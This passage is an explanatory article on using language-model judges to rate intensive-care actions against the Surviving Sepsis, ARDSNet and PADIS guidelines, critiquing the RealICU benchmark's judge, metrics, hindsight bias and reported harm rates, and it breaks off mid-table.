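# Judging intensive-care decisions against clinical guidelines with language models: Surviving Sepsis, ARDSNet and PADIS as reference standards

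## What does it mean to judge intensive care against a guideline?

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose organs are failing or close to failing. Day and night, its staff start and stop drugs, give fluids, change ventilator settings, order tests and move patients between units. Researchers now ask language models to rate these interventions, whether a clinician carried them out or another AI system proposed them, and often tell the model to judge each one against published clinical guidelines.

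Suppose a 70 kg adult has pneumonia and a mean arterial pressure (MAP, the average blood pressure over a heartbeat) of 55 mm Hg, when the usual target in shock is 65. The clinician suspects septic shock, a failure of the circulation due to infection, and orders a fluid bolus of one litre of crystalloid, a salt solution, run quickly into a vein. When the pressure stays low, the clinician starts a drug that tightens the blood vessels and gives no more fluid for the next three hours. A reviewer could use the chart, the patient's outcome or a guideline to judge whether one litre was right, and might reach a different answer with each.

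The patient's chart is the easiest standard to use. If the clinician gave a litre of fluid, a model that proposes a litre is marked correct. Much of this work draws its charts from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which supplied cases for *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) and many other papers. Researchers get access under a credentialed data use agreement, and *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) ran every language model on a local server so that no patient's text went to an online service.

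A chart records what a clinician thought best at the time, on incomplete information. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *RealICU*, had senior ICU physicians review 2,196 recorded actions with the whole stay in front of them. The physicians rated 72.45% best practice, 22.36% acceptable and 5.19% potentially harmful. Because they knew how each stay went, the 5.19% is not a rate of careless mistakes. But scoring a model by how closely it matches the chart gives it credit for repeating those potentially harmful actions, which are the ones a judge meant to catch harm needs to flag.

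A single patient's outcome is very weak evidence of whether a treatment decision was good. Patients can die despite good treatment or recover despite poor treatment, and nobody can check how the same patient would have done with two litres of fluid instead of one. Comparing large groups helps only partly. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) cites an observational study of 612 US hospitals in which sepsis patients who received a moderate volume of fluid (about 4 litres) died less often than those who received about 1.6 or about 6.1 litres. But doctors chose those volumes partly by how ill each patient looked, so the effect of the fluid is hard to separate from the patient's existing chances of survival.

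The sepsis panel suggests at least 30 mL of crystalloid per kg of body weight in the first three hours. For this patient that is 2.1 litres, and the clinician gave one litre, less than half. The panel acknowledges that the figure rests on observational studies and that no one has run a prospective trial of different starting volumes. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM), which co-sponsors the sepsis guideline, also has its own fluid guideline, where the wording is "up to 30 mL/kg", so one litre complies with it.

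If the patient also has heart failure, no trial settles whether the 30 mL/kg mark should still apply. *Evidence-based fluid resuscitation of the septic HFpEF patient*, a review of the previous edition's advice for patients with a stiff, poorly filling heart, criticizes that edition for not distinguishing them from everyone else. Prescott and colleagues, by contrast, cite a retrospective analysis in which patients who did not reach the mark had higher odds of dying in hospital, including those with heart failure. They add that harm from fluid generally appears at far larger volumes, such as above 50 mL/kg.

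Three standards are often used in this kind of judging. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline, written jointly by ESICM and the US-based Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM), covers adults with sepsis from the ambulance to recovery at home. PADIS is an SCCM guideline on pain, agitation and sedation, delirium, immobility and sleep disruption in ICU patients. ARDSNet is a protocol that a US research network wrote to standardise how hospitals ventilated patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS, a severe inflammatory lung injury) in a clinical trial. No guideline panel voted on it and its instructions are not graded, though people often list it with the other two as if it were also a society guideline.

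### How a panel arrives at a recommendation

Most of the vocabulary a judge needs comes from GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). More than 110 guideline organisations endorse this method, according to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (Lima, Mirza and Guyatt, 2023).

A guideline panel begins with a question that specifies a population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO), as *Core GRADE 1* (2025) sets out. For the fluid bolus, the question would be roughly whether giving adults with septic shock at least 30 mL/kg in three hours reduces deaths compared with giving less. Whoever applies the answer has to check that the patient belongs to that population. Lima and colleagues give the example of a clinician whose patients tend to arrive five hours after a stroke, when a strong recommendation for clot-dissolving treatment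 covers only the first 4.5 hours.

The panel then gathers the studies and rates its certainty of evidence, meaning its confidence in the estimated effects, as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. The panel also considers whether the studies are prone to bias, are too small to give precise estimates, disagree with one another, address the question only indirectly, or give a skewed picture because less favourable results went unpublished.

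The panel then decides what to advise. It makes a strong recommendation ("we recommend") when the benefits clearly outweigh the harms, or vice versa, and a conditional one ("we suggest") when the balance is closer. Older editions of the sepsis guideline called conditional recommendations "weak". Lima and colleagues take a strong recommendation to imply that all or almost all well-informed patients would make the same choice, and a conditional one to imply that most would. This difference should directly affect how harshly a judge treats a departure. In the 69-member sepsis panel, a recommendation needed at least 80% agreement, and the panel could reword and revote a new statement twice.

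Strength and certainty are separate ratings. The full list in SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) includes nearly every pairing of the two:

| Advice for adults with sepsis or septic shock | Strength | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use starches for resuscitation | Strong | High |
| In septic shock, give antimicrobials immediately, ideally within 1 hour of recognition | Strong | Very low |
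| Use balanced crystalloids rather than 0.9% saline | Conditional | Moderate |
| In septic shock, give at least 30 mL/kg of crystalloid in the first 3 hours | Conditional | Low |

The combination in the second row, a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence, should be rare by GRADE's own norms. Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, restricts strong recommendations to high or moderate certainty in all but special circumstances. A life-threatening condition is one of these: if delay might kill, a panel may strongly recommend speed without good evidence that it helps. The sepsis panel reasons much the same way about blood cultures, which it strongly recommends on low certainty because sepsis is deadly and the right antibiotic matters. Lima and colleagues nonetheless tell clinicians to treat a strong recommendation on low certainty as a warning sign about the guideline. *Strong recommendations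 from low certainty evidence* (2023) cites earlier studies that found this combination to be common, in 12% to 50% of recommendations.

The third row shows the opposite case. A panel can be fairly sure of an effect and still think it small, or worthwhile only for some patients. The advice on balanced crystalloids, for example, has an exception for patients with traumatic brain injury, for whom the panel suggests saline.

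Evidence in intensive care is usually thin. Azevedo, Myatra and Hammond (2026), who all sat on the guideline panel, write in *Using the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines in Practice* that most of the sepsis recommendations rest on low-quality evidence and only a minority on randomised trials.

Some statements in a guideline carry no grade. A good practice statement (earlier editions say "best practice statement") covers advice so plainly right that a formal evidence review would be pointless or impossible, such as starting treatment for septic shock immediately. The sepsis panel requires these statements to meet six conditions, including that the advice is clear and actionable and that its net benefit is unequivocal. On other questions, the panel finds "insufficient evidence" and makes no recommendation. One example is methylene blue, a dye that can raise blood pressure in hard-to-treat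 shock. An "in our practice" note beside that entry reports that 69% of panelists never or almost never use it as rescue therapy. The panel states that such notes describe habits and are not guidance, but a judge skimming for an answer could easily miss this distinction.

Some recommendations are deliberately open. For a patient who has had the first 30 mL/kg of fluid and still shows poor blood flow to the organs, the panel suggests either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid, depending on the patient and the hospital. Many recommendations also come with remarks that qualify them. In three remarks on the initial 30 mL/kg bolus, the panel advises clinicians to consider the individual patient when choosing the volume, reassess often, and use an adjusted or ideal weight when body mass index is above 30.

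### What a language-model judge does

Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, define an AI judge as a model that grades another AI system's work against written criteria, and whose verdict people or software then act on. In intensive care, the same technique is also used to grade what human clinicians did. Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish a judge from an automated rule. Ordinary software is better at checking whether a patient received 30 mL/kg of fluid, because that only requires dividing volume by weight. A judge is useful for deciding whether the patient should have received that much given the state of their lungs and heart, which takes interpretation.

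The judge receives part of the patient's record, the action to be judged, and instructions that give the criteria and the permitted labels. It returns a label, often with a reason. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026), six models read logs of AI agents working in a test health-record system. For each log, the judge reported whether there was an error, its confidence, and the step and type of any error. Ghafouri also varied how much of the log each judge saw, because an agent can skip a required blood test and still give the same final answer, and a judge that sees only the answer cannot detect the omission.

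A language-model judge told to apply a guideline by name relies on what it learned in training unless the prompt includes the text, and it may not be able to tell which edition it is applying. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that 132 steered the judge through its prompt, while only six had it consult retrieved material such as guidelines or drug references. Of the 54 studies on clinical decision support, only eight concerned treatment and 19 concerned diagnosis and screening.

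### Comparing a judge with clinicians

The usual test of a judge is to compare its labels with clinicians' labels for the same cases. Abou Mrad and colleagues want several clinicians to label the cases independently, using the same written criteria and without seeing the judge's scores, so that a reader can tell the judge's errors from ordinary disagreement among doctors. Abou Mrad and colleagues also describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists, working from the same guidelines and transcripts, reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. A judge's measured agreement with clinicians can also vary greatly with the choice of reference. In one study that Li and colleagues review, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time.

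Raw agreement, the share of cases where judge and clinicians give the same label, is the obvious measure and a poor one when most actions are fine. Four others recur throughout this field. Treat "harmful" as the label of interest. Precision is the share of the judge's harmful labels that the clinicians share. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of the clinicians' harmful labels that the judge finds. F1 combines them:

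F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only when both are high. Cohen's kappa takes raw agreement and discounts what two raters would reach by luck, given how often each uses each label:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no better than chance.

Suppose clinicians call five of 100 ICU actions harmful. Judges A and B below follow an example that Abou Mrad and colleagues constructed for AI-written notes, and judge C performs more typically.

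| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught (of 5) | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| False alarms (of 95 fine actions) | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Raw agreement | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | undefined | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.64 | 0.42 |

Judge A calls everything fine and is useless as a safety check, yet it agrees with the clinicians 95% of the time, as often as judge B, which misses nothing harmful. Kappa distinguishes the two by correcting for chance agreement. The clinicians label 5% of cases "harmful" and judge B labels 10%, so by chance both would choose "harmful" in 0.5% of cases and "fine" in 85.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.86, and judge B's kappa is (0.95 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or 0.64.

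F1 can also mislead, because it depends on which label one counts. If "fine" is the label of interest, judge A's precision becomes 0.95, its recall 1.00 and its F1 0.97. With three or more labels, researchers often compute an F1 for each and average them (macro-F1), which gives rare labels the same weight as common ones.

Raw agreement and kappa also differ in real data. Li and colleagues report a judge of educator dialogues and discharge summaries with 0.80 raw agreement but a kappa of 0.59, the lowest among the ten studies whose kappas they compare. The highest was 0.88, for rating the quality of medical images. Kappa still treats a missed harm and a false alarm as equal errors, though no ICU would, so when someone reports a single score, it is worth asking for the counts in the first two rows of the table.

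## How has a language model been used to judge ICU actions?

The most detailed example is RealICU, a benchmark Shen and colleagues published in May 2026. Language-model agents read an ICU record up to a given moment and propose what to do next. A language-model judge called Oracle reads the whole record, including what happened afterwards, and supplies most of the labels used to score the agents. Oracle's prompt lists Surviving Sepsis, ARDSNet and PADIS as reference standards.

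### The records and the physicians

The data come from 94 ICU stays in MIMIC-IV, one per patient. Shen and colleagues balanced the sample by length of stay (above and below 96 hours) and by outcome, so deaths are far more common in it than in an ordinary ICU. They cut each stay into 30-minute windows because clinicians took a new action about every 22 minutes on average. The four questions for each window are whether the patient is improving, stable or deteriorating, which acute problems need managing, which actions would help within the next hour, and which actions clinicians should avoid. The actions to avoid are the red flags, which a reasonable clinician might consider but which would be dangerous for this patient at this time.

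Five senior ICU physicians labelled 930 windows, about ten per stay, and at least two physicians labelled each window independently. Four fifths of the windows came from busy periods, when actions made up at least half of the recorded events. The physicians rated each recorded action as best practice, acceptable or potentially harmful, and could add actions that should have been taken but were not. The reference list of recommended actions combined these additions with the actions rated best practice or acceptable. The physicians wrote the red flags separately.

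The physicians rated 5.19% of the recorded actions, about 114, as potentially harmful, and one window in ten contained at least one of them. They approved of the rest, so the reference list is largely the recorded actions with the potentially harmful ones removed.

### What Oracle is told to do

Oracle is Gemini-3.1-pro with a long prompt. The prompt contains the patient's trajectory, names one window and sets two tasks.

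In the first task, Oracle assesses the patient. It considers circulation, breathing, kidneys and metabolism, and the nervous system, then chooses one overall status and lists the active problems. The second task is a review of every action recorded in the window, such as starting or stopping a drug, a fluid intake, a laboratory test or a transfer. For each action Oracle has to weigh two considerations:

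- **Guideline alignment.** Does the action follow established ICU guidelines? The prompt gives the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, ARDSNet, PADIS and AHA/ACC (the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology) as examples. It supplies neither their text nor an edition.
- **Contextual appropriateness.** Was the action right for this patient, given the condition, the trajectory, other illnesses and how the stay ended?

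Oracle then combines the two into one label. "Best practice" means the action follows the guidelines and suits the patient. "Acceptable" covers any action that is reasonable in context, including when the guidelines are ambiguous. "Potentially harmful" means the action carries a real risk of harm from breaking a guideline, from something particular to the patient, or from both. Oracle can also return a finding that the data are insufficient.

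The merged label doesn't show why Oracle chose it. For example, Oracle might label the one litre of fluid for the 70 kg patient with suspected septic shock acceptable because the European fluid guideline allows any volume up to 30 mL/kg, because the sepsis panel's 30 mL/kg is only a conditional recommendation, or because the patient's heart might not cope with more. These labels can't be used to measure adherence to the sepsis guideline or to tell whether naming the guidelines changed Oracle's verdicts. The prompt also has no place for recommendation strength, so departures from strong and conditional recommendations look the same. It would be easy to record the two answers separately, along with the recommendation Oracle relied on, before asking for an overall label.

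Oracle lists red flags last. Its prompt requires it to skip generic contraindications, cite evidence from the patient's own record, and leave the list empty if nothing qualifies.

The prompt includes no question about which actions were missing. The physicians could add an antibiotic that nobody had ordered, but Oracle can only rate actions in the chart. In the windows that Oracle labelled, the good actions are therefore a subset of what clinicians did. This matters a great deal for sepsis, where a typical failure is late or missing treatment.

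### How closely Oracle matches the physicians

Shen and colleagues compared Oracle's labels with the physicians' consensus on the 930 windows. They also reported how well the physicians agreed and how many labels were discarded because of disagreement.

| Task | Agreement between physicians | Oracle's F1 | Labels discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient status | 0.985 | 0.987 | 1.0% |
| Acute problems | 0.980 | 0.987 | 4.8% |
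| Recommended actions | 0.826 | 0.895 | 5.6% |
| Red flags | 0.916 | 0.964 | 13.3% |

Rating actions was the hardest task for both the physicians and Oracle. The physicians' column measures how often they agreed with each other, while Oracle was scored only on labels on which they had already agreed. Oracle's higher scores in every row therefore don't show that it is a better judge than a physician. Of the 1,220 red-flag labels, 162 were discarded for lack of consensus. Leaving them out of an F1 score is reasonable, but they are probably the most contestable cases, and an ICU would still need an answer for them.

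The F1 of 0.895 for actions is also weak evidence of how well Oracle detects harmful actions. A judge that called every action fine, like judge A in the earlier example, would score about 0.97 on the "fine" label. Without a breakdown by label, readers can't tell how many of the roughly 114 harmful actions Oracle caught.

When Oracle errs on acute problems, it tends to choose a broad description such as "hemodynamic instability" where the physicians name a specific complication such as ventilator-associated pneumonia. This matters more in a guideline check than in a summary, because guideline recommendations apply to named conditions.

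Given these scores, Shen and colleagues used Oracle to label 11,862 windows from the same 94 stays, a set they call RealICU-Scale. The larger set has many more windows per patient but adds no new patients, and an error in interpreting one long stay can recur across hundreds of windows.

### How the benchmark scores an agent

Shen and colleagues tested three models, Gemini-3.1-pro, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-235B. Each model proposed up to five actions per window, after the researchers had removed the actions recorded in that window from the model's input. Stronger models have since followed all three, so the results describe what models could do in spring 2026.

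The models received the record in four ways. The first gave them the full history, and the second gave them only the current window. The third used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program fetched the five most relevant windows. The fourth was ICU-Evo, a system built by Shen and colleagues. It keeps a running memory of recent raw events, trends in vital signs, a log of critical events, a summary every six hours, and "insights", which are hypotheses about how this patient differs from a typical one.

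A text-matching program checks whether a proposed action matches one on a reference list. It uses PubMedBERT, a language model trained on biomedical papers, to turn each phrase into a list of numbers, and counts two phrases as a match if their similarity is at least 0.5. On 100 test pairs labelled by one intensive-care specialist, it made no false matches and missed 8% of the true ones.

Two scores measure coverage. Hit@5 is the share of windows in which at least one of the five proposals matches a recommended action, and Recall@5 is the share of recommended actions that the proposals find. The harmful recommendation rate measures safety. For each stay, it takes the share of proposals that match a red flag, and then averages over stays:

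harm rate = (1 / number of stays) × sum over stays of (proposals matching a red flag / all proposals)

A proposal that matches neither list counts as neither good nor harmful. Most windows have at most one red flag, so an agent could suggest something dangerous that no annotator had listed, and the rate would not change.

In the headline result, replacing RAG with ICU-Evo raised GPT-5.4's Hit@5 from 0.480 to 0.676 but also doubled its harm rate, from 0.234 to 0.473. Shen and colleagues call this a trade-off between recall and safety. They attribute it to agents recognising part of a syndrome and proposing the whole bundle of treatments before ruling out contraindications. Of the 394 harmful cases they sorted by type, 135 involved blood pressure and the drugs that raise it, 64 involved fluids and diuretics, 54 involved anticoagulants, and 53 involved ventilation or sedation.

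### The harm rates do not add up

The paper also reports harm rates for the five largest disease groups, which cover 77 of the 94 patients (82%). Because the overall rate is an average over stays, it should equal the average of the group rates weighted by the number of patients, but the rates reported for ICU-Evo make this impossible.

| Disease group | Stays | Gemini-3.1-pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
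| Cardiovascular | 31 | 0.089 | 0.136 |
| Sepsis and infection | 15 | 0.098 | 0.158 |
| Injury and poisoning | 13 | 0.095 | 0.104 |
| Respiratory | 10 | 0.120 | 0.182 |
| Gastrointestinal and hepatic | 8 | 0.098 | 0.157 |
| Weighted average of these groups | 77 | 0.097 | 0.143 |
| Published overall rate | 94 | 0.300 | 0.473 |
| Rate the other patients would need | 17 | 1.22 | 1.97 |

Gemini's average red-flag rate of 0.300 over 94 stays is inconsistent with the table. To give that average, the rates for individual stays must sum to 94 × 0.300 = 28.2. The 77 stays in the table contribute 77 × 0.097, or about 7.4. The other 17 would have to contribute the remaining 20.8, an average of 1.22 each, but a rate cannot exceed 1. Even if every proposal for those 17 patients had been a red flag, the overall rates would be 0.26 for Gemini and 0.30 for GPT-5.4. Qwen3-235B's published rate of 0.117 is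 possible, since it implies a rate of about 0.09 in the remaining patients.

Other figures in the paper support the same conclusion. When Shen and colleagues removed any one of the five memory components from the Gemini version, the harm rate fell from 0.300 to between 0.087 and 0.099. It is hard to see why five different components would each account for two thirds of the harm. On RealICU-Scale, ICU-Evo's harm rates are 0.087 with Gemini and 0.090 with GPT-5.4.

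Gemini's published coverage looks wrong as well. Its Hit@5 of 0.676 and Recall@5 of 0.534 are identical to GPT-5.4's and too high for its own group figures, which average about 0.55 and 0.34. Perhaps someone copied the GPT-5.4 numbers into Gemini's row. The apparent error in the harm rates may have a different cause, such as counting windows with at least one flagged proposal instead of individual proposals. The 394 harmful cases would give a rate of 0.42 across the 930 windows, not far from 0.473, but this is a guess.

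The correction changes the main finding, leaving little evidence that agents must become more dangerous as they cover more of the right actions. Weighted by patients, the group figures give GPT-5.4 a Hit@5 of 0.47 with RAG and 0.69 with ICU-Evo, with harm rates of 0.13 and 0.14. Giving the same model the full history led to a higher harm rate (0.17) and a lower Hit@5 (0.42). On RealICU-Scale, GPT-5.4 had a higher Hit@5 and a slightly lower harm rate with ICU-Evo than with RAG. Still, roughly one proposal in seven to ten matches a red flag, which is far too many for an unsupervised system.

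Gemini-3.1-pro is also both the judge and one of the models being judged. Li and colleagues list bias towards models of the judge's own family among the known problems of such evaluations. The physicians' labels offer a partial check, since they do not depend on Gemini. If Oracle's labels were biased towards Gemini, its accuracy should rise more than other models' when those labels replace the physicians'. On patient status, at least, Gemini gains less than GPT-5.4. With ICU-Evo, Gemini's accuracy rises from 0.459 to 0.519 and GPT-5.4's from 0.312 to 0.438. This is weak evidence against bias, because the two sets contain different windows and the larger one reaches much later into the stays. A judge from another model family would have been a better test.

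### Concentrated salt for a patient with high sodium

Shen and colleagues report two failures in detail. The first patient is a 55-year-old woman on her eighth day in intensive care after a severe subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The pressure inside her skull had earlier exceeded 40 mm Hg. A standard treatment is hyperosmolar therapy, which uses a concentrated solution of mannitol or salt to draw water out of the brain. This treatment also concentrates the blood, and hers was already concentrated, with a sodium of 155 mEq/L (normal is about 135 to 145) and an osmolality of 325 mOsm/kg.

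The physicians marked routine hyperosmolar therapy as a red flag and allowed an emergency dose only as a last resort, if the brain began to herniate (be forced out of its compartment by pressure). ICU-Evo proposed boluses of mannitol or 3% saline whenever intracranial pressure stayed above 20 to 22 mm Hg. The red flag is fair because that is a routine threshold, but the physicians also listed "impending herniation" among the patient's current problems, so she was evidently close to the point where they would allow an emergency dose.

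The error fairly clearly came from ICU-Evo's memory. One stored insight described this patient's pressure spikes and recommended aggressive, anticipatory hyperosmolar treatment. The trend memory tracks vital signs and kept no sodium values, so the memory contained nothing to contradict the insight.

The Surviving Sepsis, ARDSNet and PADIS guidelines would not have settled this case, because none of them covers treatment of raised pressure in the skull. The verdict was based on two blood results and knowledge of what the drug does. Oracle's merged label would not distinguish it from a verdict based on a guideline.

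The window also shows that coverage can be a poor measure of good care. The published reference list has two actions, temperature management and monitoring of respiratory secretions, though Shen and colleagues say they discarded routine monitoring. ICU-Evo got credit for a match when it proposed norepinephrine to maintain blood flow to the brain, which resembles neither action. It got no credit for proposing electrolyte checks every one to two hours, although the danger to this patient was their sodium level.

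### Oxygen for a patient with Eisenmenger physiology

The second patient has Eisenmenger physiology, in which long-standing high pressure in the lungs drives some blood through a heart defect from the right side to the left, so that it bypasses the lungs. Extra oxygen does little for that blood, and this patient's normal oxygen saturation is 85–93%, well below a healthy person's.

The day-four window contains four entries. Three appear to record the same 300 mL of water taken by mouth, and the fourth is a body weight. The physicians judged the patient stable and wrote a red flag against titrating oxygen to a saturation above 95%. They added that the patient should get oxygen only if saturation fell below 85% or symptoms appeared.

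ICU-Evo proposed continuing oxygen at 4 litres per minute with a target of 88–92%, "avoiding over-oxygenation". RealICU counted this as a match with the red flag, which is wrong as far as the target is concerned. A range of 88–92% lies within the patient's baseline, excludes everything above 95%, and addresses the same concern that led the physicians to write the warning. A text matcher can easily miss the difference, since both phrases are about adjusting supplemental oxygen to a saturation goal and differ mainly in the numbers. The 100 calibration pairs produced no false matches, but a set that small gives little assurance about phrases that differ only in a threshold or a direction.

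A better argument for the red flag is that the physicians might well have objected to continuing oxygen at all, because the patient's saturation had been between 88% and 94% over the preceding hours, above the 85% at which they would give it. That disagreement, over whether to wean a stable patient off a low flow of oxygen, would be much milder than the error RealICU recorded, but the harm rate does not distinguish between the two. With four proposals in the window, this one match gives a rate of 25%.

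None of the four proposals earned credit, because the only reference actions were giving the patient water to drink and weighing the patient. ICU-Evo's first proposal was to hold or reduce diuretics. This was sensible, since the physicians had listed low blood pressure sensitive to fluid loss among the patient's problems, but it matched no reference action.

Shen and colleagues present the case as an example of anchoring, in which an agent commits to an early reading of the patient and fails to revise it. They also point out that removing the insight memory from the Qwen version raised Hit@5 from 0.526 to 0.601. But removing the trend, event or trajectory memory also raised it, to between 0.557 and 0.595, and removing the insights increased the harm rate from 0.117 to 0.141. Anchoring may well be real, since *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports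 a related weakness. The sodium case illustrates anchoring better than the oxygen case.

### Judging with the outcome in view

Both the physicians and Oracle knew how each stay ended. Shen and colleagues defend this by arguing that hospital quality reviews also look back over the full case, and that the best action often becomes clear only later. Their argument holds for some purposes. If a patient's blood pressure collapses each time clinicians remove fluid, the later record shows that diuretics are dangerous for that patient, and a red flag based on that record is useful. But whether a clinician decided well depends on what the clinician could have known at the time, because a drug can be the right choice when it is given and still turn out to do harm.

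Oracle's prompt instructs it to consider "the eventual outcome known to you", but also to be fair to the clinician and not demand "impossible foresight". If a sensible decision came before anyone discovered a missed diagnosis, Oracle should say so in its rationale. The prompt also warns against confusing a bad outcome with bad care. These instructions are sensible, but Shen and colleagues did not test whether Oracle can follow them, and experiments on doctors give reason to doubt that it can.

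Caplan, Posner and Cheney ran the classic experiment, reported in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991). They took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 anaesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to rate the care. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

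Later work has found the same thing in other specialties. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) gave 191 Dutch physicians written cases with a good outcome, a bad outcome or no stated outcome (*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*). The table shows how many rated the care adequate.

| Case, with the quality of care set in advance | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
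|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma (below-average care) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor care) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the abdominal pain case, a bad outcome made good care look inadequate. In the chest pain case, the larger distortion was that a good outcome made poor care look acceptable. In a fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the outcome made no difference. A judge who knows the outcome can therefore be too harsh or too lenient, and is most likely to err when the care is open to criticism, which is when a verdict is most useful.

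Reviewers may also believe they are judging the decision when the outcome is influencing them. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) had 62 supervisors grade trainees who made the same diagnostic oversight in both versions of a case. The average grade was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm, on a scale where 6 is a pass. Yet about 97% of the supervisors' comments concerned the trainee's process. So an Oracle rationale that mentions only the patient's state at the time would not prove that the outcome had no influence.

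A patient's death affects reviewers' judgments in a similar way to an injury. *Hindsight bias critically impacts on clinicians’ assessment of care quality* (2019) found that doctors reviewing case notes were, in some cases, markedly more critical of identical care when the patient died. RealICU's physicians were senior, but it is unclear whether seniority weakens the bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of a 1988 psychology experiment, cites a suggestion that it does, but Plaum and colleagues found no effect of experience.

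The RealICU labels may still be correct, but the 5.19% figure for potentially harmful actions could be too high because the sample contains so many deaths, or too low because good outcomes concealed poor decisions. The physicians' high agreement doesn't rule out either error, since two reviewers who both know that a patient died may share the same bias. An Oracle that had learned to reproduce this bias would score better against their labels.

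Written standards might reduce hindsight bias. Caplan and colleagues gave their reviewers no explicit criteria and asked them to rely on their own judgement of reasonable practice. *Hindsight bias in medicolegal expert reports*, a letter to an Australian medical journal, argues that the bias is worse where no accepted guideline exists. That argument is perhaps the best reason to name guidelines in Oracle's prompt. But Oracle receives only their names, and the instruction to consider context reintroduces the outcome.

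Language models also have trouble ignoring information they already have. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gave models explicit cutoff dates and found that later events, known from training, often influenced their answers anyway. Oracle has the future in its prompt, which is probably harder to ignore. In a related setting, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that showing a judge earlier scores makes its own scores less independent.

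*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (November 2026) suggests that deleting the final outcome from a record would not be enough to remove hindsight. The audit gave four models different descriptions of the same emergency patients and asked for a diagnosis. The models were right 25.4% of the time with information recorded around arrival, 39.7% with a summary of the kind that benchmarks use, and 45.3% with the history from the discharge summary. Deleting the names of diagnoses left the gaps unchanged, because symptom words and abbreviations still pointed to the answer. The gaps are an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, since some of the difference may reflect things a doctor could have learned at the bedside. Six interactive agents kept nearly the same ranking whichever description they read. If the same holds for judging treatments, RealICU's comparisons between agents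 are more trustworthy than its absolute rates.

Shen and colleagues note that Oracle's status ratings differ between survivors and non-survivors from admission onwards, and they take this as support for the labels. Sicker patients do look worse from the start, but a judge given information about who later died could produce the same pattern.

They also compare Oracle's F1 of 0.987 on patient status with the 0.365 that ICU-Evo reached on the same Gemini model, and conclude that agents have the medical knowledge but fail to integrate evidence over time. Part of this gap must come from Oracle's access to what happened next. The paper has no score for physicians without that access, so nobody can tell how large that part is. The status task also seems odd, because 63% of the physician-labelled windows are "stable" and an agent that always gave that answer would have been more accurate than every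 system tested. The best system reached 45.9%.

A direct test would follow the approach of Caplan and colleagues. Researchers could run Oracle twice on the same windows, once with the full stay and once with the record cut off at the end of the window, and count how many action labels change. They could also swap the outcome in the record, so that a patient who died is shown as surviving. Neither version needs new physician labels.

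## What can be checked against the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline?

Oracle's prompt names the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline but includes none of its text. A judge with the text in hand could check a good deal more, though less than the size of the document suggests. The 2026 adult edition has 129 statements, 46 of them on new questions. SCCM publishes them all with their grades, and a count of its list gives 98 graded recommendations:

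| | High certainty | Moderate | Low | Very low | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Conditional | 0 | 11 | 31 | 37 | 1 | 80 |

"Mixed" recommendations have different certainty for different parts. The other 31 statements have no grade: 19 are good practice statements and 12 report insufficient evidence. (The list prints one good practice statement twice, so that count may be off by one.)

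Nearly three quarters of the graded recommendations rest on evidence of low or very low certainty. Only 12 are strong recommendations with high or moderate certainty throughout, and a judge can most safely call a departure from one of these an error. They include avoiding starches, starting insulin once blood glucose reaches 180 mg/dL, and giving drugs to prevent clots unless there is a contraindication. Three of the 12 concern ventilator settings, where the advice overlaps with ARDSNet.

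An ICU record would contain little information about many of the other statements. The last 30 on the list concern goals of care, handovers and recovery after discharge, and several earlier ones are addressed to hospitals.

### Five parts of a check

To apply a recommendation to a patient, a judge has to establish whom it covers, when timing starts, what the action is, what threshold counts as having done it, and which exceptions justify departing from it. The table lists these details for antibiotics, the first fluid, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the vessels) and mean arterial pressure (MAP). "Not stated" means that Prescott and colleagues did not specify the detail in the recommendation.

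| Who it covers | Clock starts | Action | Threshold | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any suspected septic shock; probable or definite sepsis without shock | Recognition | Give antibiotics | Immediately, ideally within 1 hour | Not stated |
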